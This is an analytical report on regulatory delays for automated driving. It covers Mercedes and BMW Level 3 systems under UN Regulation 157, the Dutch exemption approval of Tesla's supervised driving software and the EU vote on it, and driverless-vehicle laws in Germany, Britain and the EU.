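The lag for Drive Pilot in Germany is about 14 months if the capability date is the first public offer of a Level 3 car, Honda's launch in March 2021, and 58 months if it is Audi's announcement in July 2017. The 14-month figure is almost certainly too low. Nobody in Europe could sell a Level 3 car without a rule, so the missing rule delayed the capability date as well as the sale. The same problem will affect any function that faces an approval gate (a point at which the law forbids sale until an authority agrees) in all of its likely first markets.

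A more useful estimate starts from Audi's planned production date. If the A8's system was ready at some point in 2018, the wait for a rule lasted two to three years, and approval and launch took another 16 months. Those 16 months include both the KBA's review and Mercedes's own preparation, which outsiders can't separate without knowing when Mercedes applied.

Other countries had to recognise Germany's approval of the vehicle, but their traffic laws could still forbid drivers to look away. In an April 2026 analysis, S&P Global found that only a few countries, such as Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany, had put the Level 3 rules into national law. In most of the others, the wait for Drive Pilot had therefore not ended when Mercedes withdrew it, which makes it a censored case, where only a minimum lag is known.

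### Raising the limit to 130 km/h

Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the 60 km/h version had even taken effect. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* record the reactions:

- Austria, China, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the European Commission broadly supported the idea.
- Switzerland opposed it. It was revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h and considered a change at that point counterproductive.
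- Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it. They pointed to the framework document that set GRVA's priorities for automated driving.

Switzerland objected to the timing, and the other three countries to the order of work. None of them objected that 130 km/h would be unsafe. Canada and the United States also do not apply Regulation 157. By February 2021 Japan supported the drafting, though it found the timetable ambitious. *自動運転に関する国際基準策定の取組、国際基準改正の概要*, a briefing by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) on the final agreement, presents Japan as a leader of the UN discussions.

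The technical questions took longer. A special group that Britain helped lead worked on following distances, wrong-way drivers, pedestrians on the motorway, and automatic braking that could ripple back through a line of cars. France pointed out that owners replace their tyres, sometimes with winter tyres, which changes how quickly the car can stop. WP.29 adopted the amendment at its 20 to 24 June 2022 session, and it took effect on 4 January 2023, about 27 months after Germany's proposal.

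The higher limit came with stricter conditions. A car that drives itself above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an automatic stop. Its sensors must have a forward range of at least 150 m at 130 km/h, compared with 46 m at 60 km/h. When it plans an ordinary lane change and detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond its sensors' range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. Regulation 79 set this assumed speed at 130 km/h for driver-ordered lane changes in Level 2 cars.

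The KBA approved Mercedes Drive Pilot for 95 km/h in December 2024, almost two years after the law allowed 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) gave the end of the decade as the target for 130 km/h. The update was free for existing cars and required no new parts, so the cars Mercedes had been selling with a 60 km/h limit already had hardware good enough for 95 km/h.

Drive Pilot was limited to 60 km/h for about 31 months between the first orders and the new approval. The UN rule forbade higher speeds for the first seven and a half months, and the delay over the remaining 23 came from development, testing and the KBA's review. The late rule may have caused part of that later delay too, because a maker can't finish testing against requirements that are still changing.

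### The 2026 withdrawals

On 30 January 2026, Mercedes began taking orders for a facelifted S-Class without Drive Pilot. BMW then decided to drop its own system, Personal Pilot L3, from the 7 Series facelift due at the end of April. BMW, which had launched the system in March 2024 for 6,000 euros, cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

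| System | Reached customers | Top speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | Never | 60 km/h (planned) | Abandoned for the A8 in May 2020 |
| Honda Legend | March 2021, Japan | About 50 km/h | 100 cars, lease only |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | May 2022, Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Left out of the 2026 S-Class |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | March 2024, Germany | 60 km/h | Left out of the 2026 7 Series |

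Mercedes and BMW both moved to more advanced Level 2 systems. BMW's replacement for Personal Pilot, its Level 3 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. It costs 1,450 euros in the iX3, about a quarter of the price of Personal Pilot, and BMW can offer it in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*.

Mercedes calls its decision a pause. It told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and that its new Level 2 cars already had most of the technology needed. The main additions would be duplicate steering, braking and power systems. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025 without putting a system on sale.

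### Cost, demand and the permitted conditions

The withdrawals have two possible explanations. One is that approval stopped being the obstacle once Regulation 157 was in force, and Level 3 then failed because it cost too much and too few people wanted it. In that case, a faster regulator would have brought the same commercial failure forward by a few years. The other is that regulators allowed such a narrow product that demand never had a chance to develop, so a wider rule might have produced a successful one.

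The strongest evidence that cost and demand limited Level 3 driving is what carmakers did after January 2023. BMW launched its system with a 60 km/h limit more than a year after the UN rule began allowing 130 km/h. Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h but dropped the system about a year after the faster version went on sale. Regulators were also not the only cause of the low speeds, since Audi chose 60 km/h in 2017, before any UN rule for Level 3 existed. The American version of Drive Pilot had nearly the same limit, 40 mph, even though the United States does not apply Regulation 157. However, it worked only in California and Nevada, and state rules may have affected its speed.

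The main argument for the second reading is the size of the market. Sensors, duplicate systems and testing cost about as much to develop for one country as for thirty. Traffic law in most countries still did not allow Level 3, so Mercedes and BMW had to recover that cost mostly from buyers of expensive saloons in Germany. Even there, the early 60 km/h limit meant that the system usually switched off once traffic moved freely, so drivers who paid 5,000 euros for it could generally use it only in traffic jams in good weather.

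S&P Global lists high cost, weak demand, low usefulness and slow regulation without choosing between these explanations, and concludes that the first Level 3 systems worked technically but could not earn back their cost. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. His statement fits both explanations, because a wider market would also have raised demand.

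Sales figures from before and after the move to 95 km/h would be the best test, but the heise online and electrive reports on the withdrawals include none. The dates still support a partial answer. In Germany, the law was the main obstacle until January 2021 and kept the permitted speed low until January 2023. After that, cost and engineering mattered more. Traffic law abroad still limited the market, which made the cost problem in Germany worse.

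Regulation also affected Level 3 by allowing a competing product. Hands-off Level 2 driving at 130 km/h lacks Level 3's one advantage, the freedom to look away, but it works on most motorway journeys and costs far less. Once BMW could get it approved and sell it across Europe, paying 6,000 euros for a system that worked only up to 60 km/h was hard to justify.

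## Hands-off assistance: UN Regulation 171 and Tesla's system in the Netherlands

The hands-off assistance that BMW chose over Level 3 falls under UN Regulation 171, a rule for Level 2 systems that took effect on 22 September 2024. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does more than that rule allows. The Dutch authority RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 through the EU's exemption procedure, about five and a half years after the first American customers received it. EU governments have not yet voted on extending the exemption to the whole bloc, though their committee may vote on 15 December 2026. Tesla now sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving.

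### The rule for driver assistance

Regulation 79 sorted automatic steering into categories and left three of them without tests. Regulation 171 covers any Level 2 system that steers and controls speed together for a sustained period while the driver stays responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) describes its purpose as filling the gap left by the 03 series of Regulation 79.

Under Regulation 79, an approval authority mostly measures each function against set figures. Regulation 171 instead requires the maker to declare what its system can do and where its limits lie. The authority then audits the maker's documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads, and the maker monitors the system after sale. A car must meet a requirement worded with "shall" in every relevant test, while "shall aim to" allows some failures in difficult circumstances. The requirements for avoiding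 collisions and reading speed limits use the weaker wording.

Some of the old limits remain, including the cap of 3 m/s² on a car's sideways acceleration. But the system must now be able to slow down for a bend. In July 2019, carmakers had wanted the test to take this ability into account.

The speed rule became important in Tesla's case. A driver may set a maximum speed above the limit the car detects, but the car must then show a warning. When the limit drops, the car must slow to the new limit. The driver may not store an instruction to exceed every limit by some margin.

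The car must also monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, warn a driver who stops paying attention, and bring itself to a stop if the warnings have no effect. The drafters conceded that such monitoring cannot detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres by who starts them. Its original version has requirements for lane changes that the driver orders and for those that the car proposes and the driver confirms. The paragraph on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself contains only the word "Reserved".

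WP.29 has been widening the regulation in stages. In April 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety campaign group in Brussels, wrote to the European Commission about Tesla's approval. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) refers to a 01 series of amendments and a forthcoming 02 series. By June, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), an authority could already approve hands-off driving on motorways.

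| Version | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from September 2024 | Manoeuvres that the driver orders or confirms | Manoeuvres that the system starts |
| 01 series | Hands-off driving on motorways, with manoeuvres that the system starts | The same on other roads |
| 02 series, forthcoming in April 2026 | Manoeuvres that the system starts in towns, while the driver stays "visually engaged" | Apparently, combining those manoeuvres with hands-off driving away from motorways |

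GRVA considered the 02 series on 21 January 2026. ETSC's *Briefing* called this the penultimate step before a WP.29 decision. Britain and Japan later asked to pause further work on the regulation. Tesla's system went beyond what even the 02 series would allow, so waiting for that version would not have been enough.

### Article 39 and the earlier hands-off approvals

Article 39 exists for technology that is incompatible with the written rules. It works in five steps:

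1. The maker applies to one national authority. According to the legal text that two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), in *ADAS L2 developments*, reproduce, the application must explain the incompatibility, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and include test results that prove protection at least equal to what the rules provide.
2. The authority lists the exemptions the technology needs and checks the evidence for them in simulation, on a test track and on public roads. If it is satisfied, it grants a provisional approval that is valid in its own country.
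3. Other member states may recognise the provisional approval on their own roads or wait.
4. The Commission asks the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which every member state has a vote, to authorise approval for the whole EU. A yes needs at least 15 of the 27 states, and those states must hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.
5. After a yes, the approval is valid everywhere, and Article 40 obliges the Commission to start adapting the rules to the new technology. After a no, the national approvals fall. tarantas.news' *Denmark waved Tesla through* puts the notice period at six months.

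Traficom expects the adaptation in the last step to take about two years, after which every maker could use the technology without an exemption. The first maker through the procedure therefore gets a head start.

Other carmakers sought approval for hands-off driving before Tesla. RDW lists an Article 39 approval for Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and an approval for a BMW system that combines hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes. Britain, which is outside the EU procedure, approved BlueCruise in April 2023 for use on about 2,300 miles (3,700 km) of mapped motorway, less than two years after Ford launched it in the United States.

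Both companies asked for a modest step, because on a motorway the car meets no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic, and a simple failure usually leaves the driver some time to react. Tesla wanted permission for hands-off driving on nearly all roads, with the car choosing its own turns and lane changes.

### Why Tesla needed an exemption

Traficom names three departures from current law. First, the driver need not touch the wheel, even in town. Second, the car may base its speed on the surrounding traffic when it cannot identify the speed limit with confidence. The third concerns how the software is built.

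A conventional system has separate parts that sense the surroundings, plan a path and operate the controls. Tesla uses an end-to-end system, one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Engineers can write a numerical limit into a conventional planning module, but an end-to-end model learns its behaviour from examples, and Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that engineers sometimes cannot in practice hold it to specific limits. They also point out that tests are hard to repeat exactly, which weakens the usual method of certifying a car from a small set of prescribed runs.

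RDW therefore needed evidence from a lot of driving. Its assessment, as the two officials describe it, starts with an audit of the maker's safety organisation and safety concept. It then moves to test-track runs, checks of the maker's simulation tools and a kind of driving exam on public roads. The maker must keep reporting after approval, and each software update must be assessed for its effect on the exemptions.

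### The Dutch evidence

The review lasted more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which the agency published after a parliamentary debate in June 2026, gives the main figures:

- more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy cities and extreme weather;
- more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself, with its own equipment;
- data from 1.8 million km that test cars had driven in Europe with the system.

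RDW statistically compared the European test cars with the most recent Tesla models that met European safety rules and did not have FSD. It says it verified how Tesla collected the data and that its own data experts reviewed Tesla's analysis.

Choosing recent Teslas was sensible because it keeps the benefits of newer brakes or better crash-avoidance technology from being attributed to the system, but it doesn't account for differences between drivers. Before approval, ordinary European owners could not use the system, and in Finland, for example, the test permits covered the manufacturer's own drivers. A test driver who knows the software's weaknesses will probably intervene sooner than an owner who has just downloaded it. The test cars may also have driven on different roads and at different times of day.

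The distance is also too short to show much about serious crashes. Dutch roads have very roughly one death for every 200 million km of driving, so none would normally occur in 1.8 million km, whether or not the system was safe. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had since driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without a relevant incident. By a statistical rule of thumb, the true incident rate could still be as high as three in 24 million km, or one in 8 million. Ruling out a death rate worse than the Dutch average would take about 600 million km without a death. At the pace of the first ten weeks, the Dutch fleet would need nearly five years to drive that far.

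RDW may still have been right to approve the system. Few new vehicle systems could pass such a test before sale, and the agency's own test runs can find dangerous behaviour that crash statistics would take years to reveal. But the approval rests mainly on RDW's judgement of how the car drives and on monitoring afterwards. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, as is normal.

The agency also went from calling the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April to calling it "at least as safe" in June, as Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* pointed out. Article 39 requires only equivalent safety, so the weaker claim is enough for approval.

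### Tesla's studies and its pressure on the review

Tesla ran a campaign alongside the review. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (October 2026) carried a Reuters investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. Reuters also asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine the studies Tesla had sent to governments after the Dutch approval.

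Those studies compared FSD cars driven by Tesla's professional engineering drivers with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners in Europe. The FSD sample was too small to calculate crash rates, so Tesla instead counted honking, low use of the indicators, rapid acceleration or braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering. The researchers accepted that hard braking can indicate danger, though its link to crashes is not well established. They considered honking and indicator use poor measures. All seven said the study gave no evidence for Tesla's central claim that the system prevents fatal crashes.

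Tesla had also sent American statistics to Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). RDW says it did not rely on them. The Norwegian road authority, which had seen the Dutch data, partly supports this. It told Reuters that the data differed from what Tesla publishes.

The emails about the review are more awkward for RDW. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, goes through them:

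- In November 2024 a Tesla employee called the start of vehicle tests that month "mission critical for our leadership", which would judge RDW's goodwill by whether it met the date.
- In April 2025 Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until it received an hourly account for each employee. A week later an RDW employee asked Tesla for suggestions on reducing the effort.
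- Tesla argued that its own test reports should replace tests witnessed by an inspector. RDW offered to watch some of the tests remotely.
- When Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates sent over the air, an RDW employee replied that the agency did not want to go too deeply into technical details.

The last exchange is probably the most worrying, because later updates can change the product RDW approved. Five experts on autonomous-vehicle regulation who read the correspondence for Reuters doubted RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that it assesses all makers objectively and independently, and that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of assessment.

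Some evidence suggests the pressure had limits. Tesla had publicly urged its drivers to thank RDW for a decision planned for February 2026. RDW asked them to stop contacting it and said their messages would not affect the schedule. The approval came two months later than planned. The emails reported so far show RDW making the review easier for Tesla, but they do not show it overlooking a failed test.

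Outsiders can't check which matters more, because RDW has not published its test results or its method. It cites a duty to protect manufacturers' information. Tesla asked in April 2025 for confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document, but RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Six other European regulators also refused to release performance data. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has worked on European rules for automated driving, saw no reason to keep the test results secret.

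### National recognition and the EU vote

Lithuania was the first country to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026). Belgium and Denmark recognised it on 10 June. By late November nearly a dozen countries had joined the Netherlands, and Italy was the most populous of them, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

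Other regulators relied heavily on the Dutch work, so a mistake in it would have carried over into their decisions, though some also assessed the system themselves. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reported that a Danish official praised the car's performance in Copenhagen's rush hour. The Danish motoring association FDM, however, found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

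Finland held back, although Traficom's overall view was positive and it accepted that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver. Traficom worried most about the moment when the driver has to take over. A hands-off driver must first reach for a wheel that the system may be turning, and some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Tesla warns in its manual that the system can make sudden mistakes, and the time it takes to reach for the wheel could matter at speed on a slippery road. Traficom also worried about overtaking on winding two-way roads, where hills and bends block the cameras' view.

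Traficom expected the EU vote in October, but disagreement over speeding pushed it to December. The Commission then moved the committee meeting from 1 to 15 December. As of 5 December, the governments had not voted.

Because of the population threshold, many national approvals did little to settle the EU vote on the exemption. Germany and France together have about 34 per cent of the EU's population, so if both had voted no, the remaining 25 states would have held about 66 per cent. EU rules require at least four states to block a measure on population alone. Two more no votes, one of them from a country with a population the size of Sweden's, would therefore have defeated the exemption even with the other 23 states in favour.

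Germany and France have both come to support EU approval of Tesla's system. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, backed a quick approval on 6 October. France said in July that it would not approve the system in its existing form, and in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced that France would vote yes (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads and prompt attention to drivers' feedback.

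If Germany, France, the Netherlands, Italy, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia all vote yes, Tesla would have nine states with about 58 per cent of the population. It would still need at least six more states and another 7 per cent of the population. The other countries that have recognised the approval would supply some of both, and Spain or Poland alone could supply the missing population. Approval looks likely, but the date is less certain. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the Commission confirmed in early December that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

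### What the governments changed

The most concrete change concerns speed. The version that RDW approved in April let the driver set a margin of up to 50 per cent above the detected limit, the kind of standing instruction that Regulation 171 forbids. Tesla argued that without the margin, a car that misread a sign and detected a 50 km/h limit on a faster road would hold up traffic. It also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers exceed it.

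A 50 per cent margin was far more than that problem required. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, it allowed 75 km/h, at which the car has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at the limit. A 10 per cent margin would allow 55 km/h, at which the car has 1.21 times the energy. Traficom noted that drivers could use the margin to speed deliberately, and that speeding is already very common in Finland.

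Germany and Tesla agreed on a 10 per cent speed margin in September. RDW had approved the reduction and other changes Tesla had requested by 3 November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Tesla also tightened the monitoring of drivers after pressure from France, Germany and other countries.

The same talks led to the new name. The German ministry considered "Full Self-Driving" misleading for a system that needs constant supervision. The introduction to Regulation 171 already said that makers should not market assistance under terms that national authorities have deemed misleading, but RDW had approved the system under the old name.

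The 50 per cent margin remained through 18 months of technical review but was dropped within seven months of the approval, once large countries could threaten to vote no. Sending the exemption to a vote of all member states delayed access for drivers in France and Germany, but it made the product more cautious for everyone in Europe. Until then, Dutch owners drove with the wider margin.

### The safety campaigners' case

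ETSC objects to the system and to how the EU decides on it. Against the system, it cites American insurance research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that compulsory emergency braking and lane-departure technology already prevent. It also points to the American investigations into the system and the risk that drivers will come to trust it too much over months of use.

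The lack of a proven benefit is a good argument against RDW's claim that the system improves road safety, but a weaker one against the approval, because Article 39 requires equivalent safety, not an improvement. The point about trust matters for the legal test, because RDW relies on strict driver monitoring to conclude that the system is at least as safe as others, and monitoring eyes and hands does not measure attention. ETSC asked RDW how the car responds to a driver holding a phone, how much hands-off driving slows reactions, and whether the agency had tested the system at night and in other countries. Traffic tests over 18 months could answer most of these questions, but overreliance among ordinary owners is hard to study before they have the system.

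ETSC objects to the procedure because a vote on one company's product will set policy for every company. A yes vote obliges the Commission to adapt the rules, so the committee would in effect decide whether Europe should have hands-off driving in cities. It would do so in closed meetings where outside groups cannot speak. ETSC wanted public discussions first, and a vote only after those produced a consensus. That would probably have added a long delay, because ETSC's members, carmakers and governments disagree about the basic idea.

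The group also asked who would investigate a serious crash. Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and a fault in the software would affect every car that runs it. ETSC (2026) reports that a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would analyse the monitoring data for countries that adopt its approval. RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

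### China, and which lag to record

heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026) dates the system's American availability to the end of 2020. Tesla began with a small group of customers that October and opened it to everyone in North America who had paid for it in November 2022. The lag to the Dutch approval depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting point | Months to Dutch approval |
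|---|---|
| Limited American release, October 2020 | About 66 |
| Wide North American release, November 2022 | About 40 |
| Start of RDW's review, about October 2024 | About 18 |

Only the last figure is clearly regulatory time, and even that includes Tesla's own work, because the company had to produce evidence and could revise the software during the review. An exemption procedure already existed in 2020, so the law did not prevent Tesla from applying during the four years before the review. Tesla may have needed those years to adapt the system to European roads. But the review began within weeks of Regulation 171 taking effect, which suggests that the rule helped even a system that does not comply with it, since an authority can list exemptions more easily when there is a rule to exempt a maker from.

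The first two rows are less reliable because the European and American software differ. The 2020 American release does not mark when the product Dutch drivers now use first worked, and that early version was far less capable than the software of 2026. If the lag should be measured from the day the European version was good enough, it could be much shorter than 40 months, but only Tesla's internal test results would give that date. The 10 per cent margin and the tighter driver monitoring changed the product again after approval.

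For Sweden, Finland and other countries that had not accepted the Dutch approval by early December, the lag is censored, meaning that we know only its minimum length. These waits all began with the same American release, and a yes on 15 December would end many of them at once, despite very different national debates. A statistical model that treated them as independent cases would overstate how much evidence they provide.

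The lag for China has three possible end dates, depending on what counts as lawful availability. The first is the release of a limited version of the software, which EconoTimes' *Musk Expects Tesla FSD Approvals in the EU and China in December* (2026) reports took place earlier in 2026, after regulatory clearance. The second is 4 December 2026, when Tesla began sending the software to some cars there. The third is the date of a further Chinese approval, which Musk still expected in December.

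## Driverless vehicles: national laws in Germany and Britain, and UN Regulation 185

Germany passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021 and Britain in 2024, before most driverless products were ready for sale. On 27 April 2026, no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit. Britain expects its full system to start in the second half of 2027. The European Union has let manufacturers apply for approval of driverless vehicles since 2022, but for most uses it allows only 1,500 vehicles of each type to be registered per year. UN Regulation 185, the first international rule for such vehicles, should take effect in late January 2027.

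### Germany's 2021 law and 2022 ordinance

When Germany passed its law, neither the EU nor the UN had rules on driverless vehicles, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service. The law lets a vehicle drive without a human driver, but only inside an approved operating area. A government ordinance of June 2022 added the procedures. A robotaxi company needs permission at several points:

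- The KBA must grant the vehicle an operating permit. The maker applies for it, under the text of the ordinance that Verkehrslexikon reproduces.
- The state in which the vehicle will run must approve the operating area. The law does not define how large an area may be or what it must contain. In 2024 the transport ministry published a guide so that the 16 states would decide in similar ways.
- The company needs a licence to carry paying passengers, though the ordinance already covers most of what that licence requires.

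The law also replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre. If a delivery van blocks a street and the only way past is across a solid line, for example, the vehicle must stop in a safe place with its hazard lights on. It must also send the supervisor data about the scene and propose a way round. The supervisor can approve that proposal or specify another manoeuvre. The vehicle must check the chosen manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop by itself.

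The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, is liable for damage even without fault, including damage caused by a software failure. The keeper's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the maker. German law caps liability for injuries at 10 million euros, twice the usual limit. The supervisor is liable only for negligence. This arrangement protects victims well, but insurers often can't prove a software fault because they have little access to the system's data.

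### German approvals so far

In April 2026, almost five years after the law took effect, the KBA told the parliamentary researchers that no vehicle had a Level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions. About 15 test projects with buses and shuttles were running in German cities, but no company had moved a Level 4 pilot into regular operation.

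Test permits have become broader. AEE Mobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA* reports that the Chinese developer Momenta may test on urban roads throughout Germany, without a fixed list of cities or routes. The supplier ZF has a nationwide permit that runs to the end of 2026 and excludes motorways and roads with limits above 100 km/h, EVMagz reports. These permits let companies develop their systems in traffic, but they don't replace the operating permit.

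Waymo opened its driverless taxi service in Phoenix to the public in October 2020. If that is the capability date, the German lag had reached 66 months by April 2026 and had not ended. Germany lacked a complete set of rules for only the first 20 of those months, so the missing rules can explain less than a third of the wait.

A shortage of vehicles also explains part of the delay. The KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg and several industry associations rehearsed the approval of an operating area but had to omit the real drive because they had no vehicle, according to Lobbyregister's *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026). The association of German testing bodies filled this gap in Berlin on 9 June 2026 with EDGAR, a research car from the Technical University of Munich, according to AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren*. Volkswagen plans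 to start series production of its driverless ID. Buzz AD van in Hanover in 2027 (Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026)). Both Volkswagen and Mercedes had hoped to launch robotaxis in Germany in 2026.

Industry groups put more of the blame on the rules. The digital industry association Bitkom complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that companies must prove the same safety points to both the KBA and the state. It wants the states to check only whether the roads are suitable. It also calls the full inspection every 90 days disproportionate, because the vehicles monitor themselves continuously. Companies also told researchers at the Fraunhofer institute that they feared procedures would differ between states and considered the qualifications required of supervisors too high.

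The complaint about duplicate proof is fair where the evidence is identical. But whether a junction is suitable depends partly on what the vehicle can detect and do there, so a state sometimes has to assess the vehicle to assess the road.

The parliamentary paper concludes that studies and industry see the lack of harmonised international rules as the biggest obstacle, because it stops makers from selling enough vehicles outside Germany. It also warns that the studies draw heavily on industry opinion, so their agreement with the industry is weaker evidence than it seems. One of these studies, from 2022, suggested that being limited to one country should hurt Level 4 less than Level 3, since a taxi or shuttle service can earn money there. If so, Germany's law should have been enough for a first commercial service, provided a company had had a vehicle that met it.

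The German federal government still aims to speed up the move from pilots to regular operation. *Modellregionen autonomes und vernetztes Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2026) answered 17 parliamentary questions about planned "model regions" for automated driving but gave no start date, number of vehicles or budget. The government was waiting for a working group with the states.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

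Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, sets the framework and leaves most operating detail to later rules. The transport secretary authorises a vehicle if it can travel autonomously and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. British courts already judge careless driving against a "competent and careful" driver, which is a higher standard than average driving.

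An earlier law, from 2018, let the transport secretary list vehicles as automated at their own discretion (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), in *Automated vehicles*). The new Act ties the decision to a published statement of safety principles. The government put a draft out for consultation on 17 June 2026, with ten proposed principles (Bourne (2026), in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). The minister responsible told Parliament that they cover matters such as control of the vehicle, reaction to hazards and adapting to road conditions (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Officials would use them again after authorisation, when they review a fleet's performance each year or decide whether to investigate an incident.

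The Act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the vehicle drives. This is usually the maker or the software developer. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is in control, but must take over when asked. A vehicle with nobody in that role needs a licensed operator. Under the 2018 law, the insurer still compensates injured people first and then claims against whoever was at fault, so the victim's position is much the same as in Germany. The main difference is that British law also moves the regulatory penalties for bad driving to a company.

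Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first working parts of the Act are in force and provide a legal basis for taxi-like and bus-like passenger services. Kunde's *Nissan ADventure* (2026) describes a separate, modest pilot in Cambridge, where Nissan is testing a mobility service with £3 million in funding, using a Leaf with a safety driver on board. Because a car with a safety driver still has a driver in law, the pilot does not test the new authorisation system.

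The previous government had hoped for cars without safety drivers in 2026. Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027* reported that this had moved to the second half of 2027, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the same period for full implementation, including authorisation. The safety principles still have to go to Parliament in 2027. If the date holds, the Act will take 37 to 43 months to come fully into effect, so a forecaster who recorded May 2024 as the end of Britain's wait for a rule would be wrong by more than three years.

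### The EU limit of 1,500 vehicles

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets out how an authority approves the automated driving system of a driverless vehicle. It covers passenger or goods transport within a set area, transport between two fixed points, and automated parking. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating area, but the regulation does not require a separate approval of that area, as German law does.

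Approval limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year across the EU. The limit comes from the EU's small series scheme, which exempts a vehicle from some of the ordinary type-approval rules. Driverless vehicles needed those exemptions because the ordinary rules are written for vehicles with a driver. The Commission argued in 2022 that makers had tested only a few prototypes and that a small series would provide experience quickly. Makers agreed that their numbers would stay low for two or three years.

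The Commission has lifted the limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. It had planned rules for larger series by July 2024. In May 2025 it promised to lift the limit for parking that year and for other uses by 2026 (European Commission, 2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) lifted it for parking from 24 March 2026. Robotaxis and shuttles were still under the limit when the German parliamentary researchers finished their paper on 28 May.

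Parking came first for legal as well as technical reasons. WP.29 had already adapted the UN rules on steering and braking for cars that can operate with or without a driver, so a car with automated parking could meet all the ordinary rules and no longer needed an exemption. The limit on robotaxis can end once the other UN rules accommodate vehicles with no driver at all.

There is little sign that the EU limit has held back sales, at least in Germany, where there were no permits. It may still have affected investment, because a maker has to spread development and approval costs over the vehicles it expects to register. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency report cited by CTV News. Under the EU limit, a company with one vehicle type would need more than five years to put that many on the road.

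### UN Regulation 185 and the Global Technical Regulation

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted the same requirements in two votes, once as UN Regulation 185 and once as a Global Technical Regulation. UN Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which provides for mutual recognition of approvals, while the Global Technical Regulation falls under the 1998 Agreement, which does not. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for the Global Technical Regulation.

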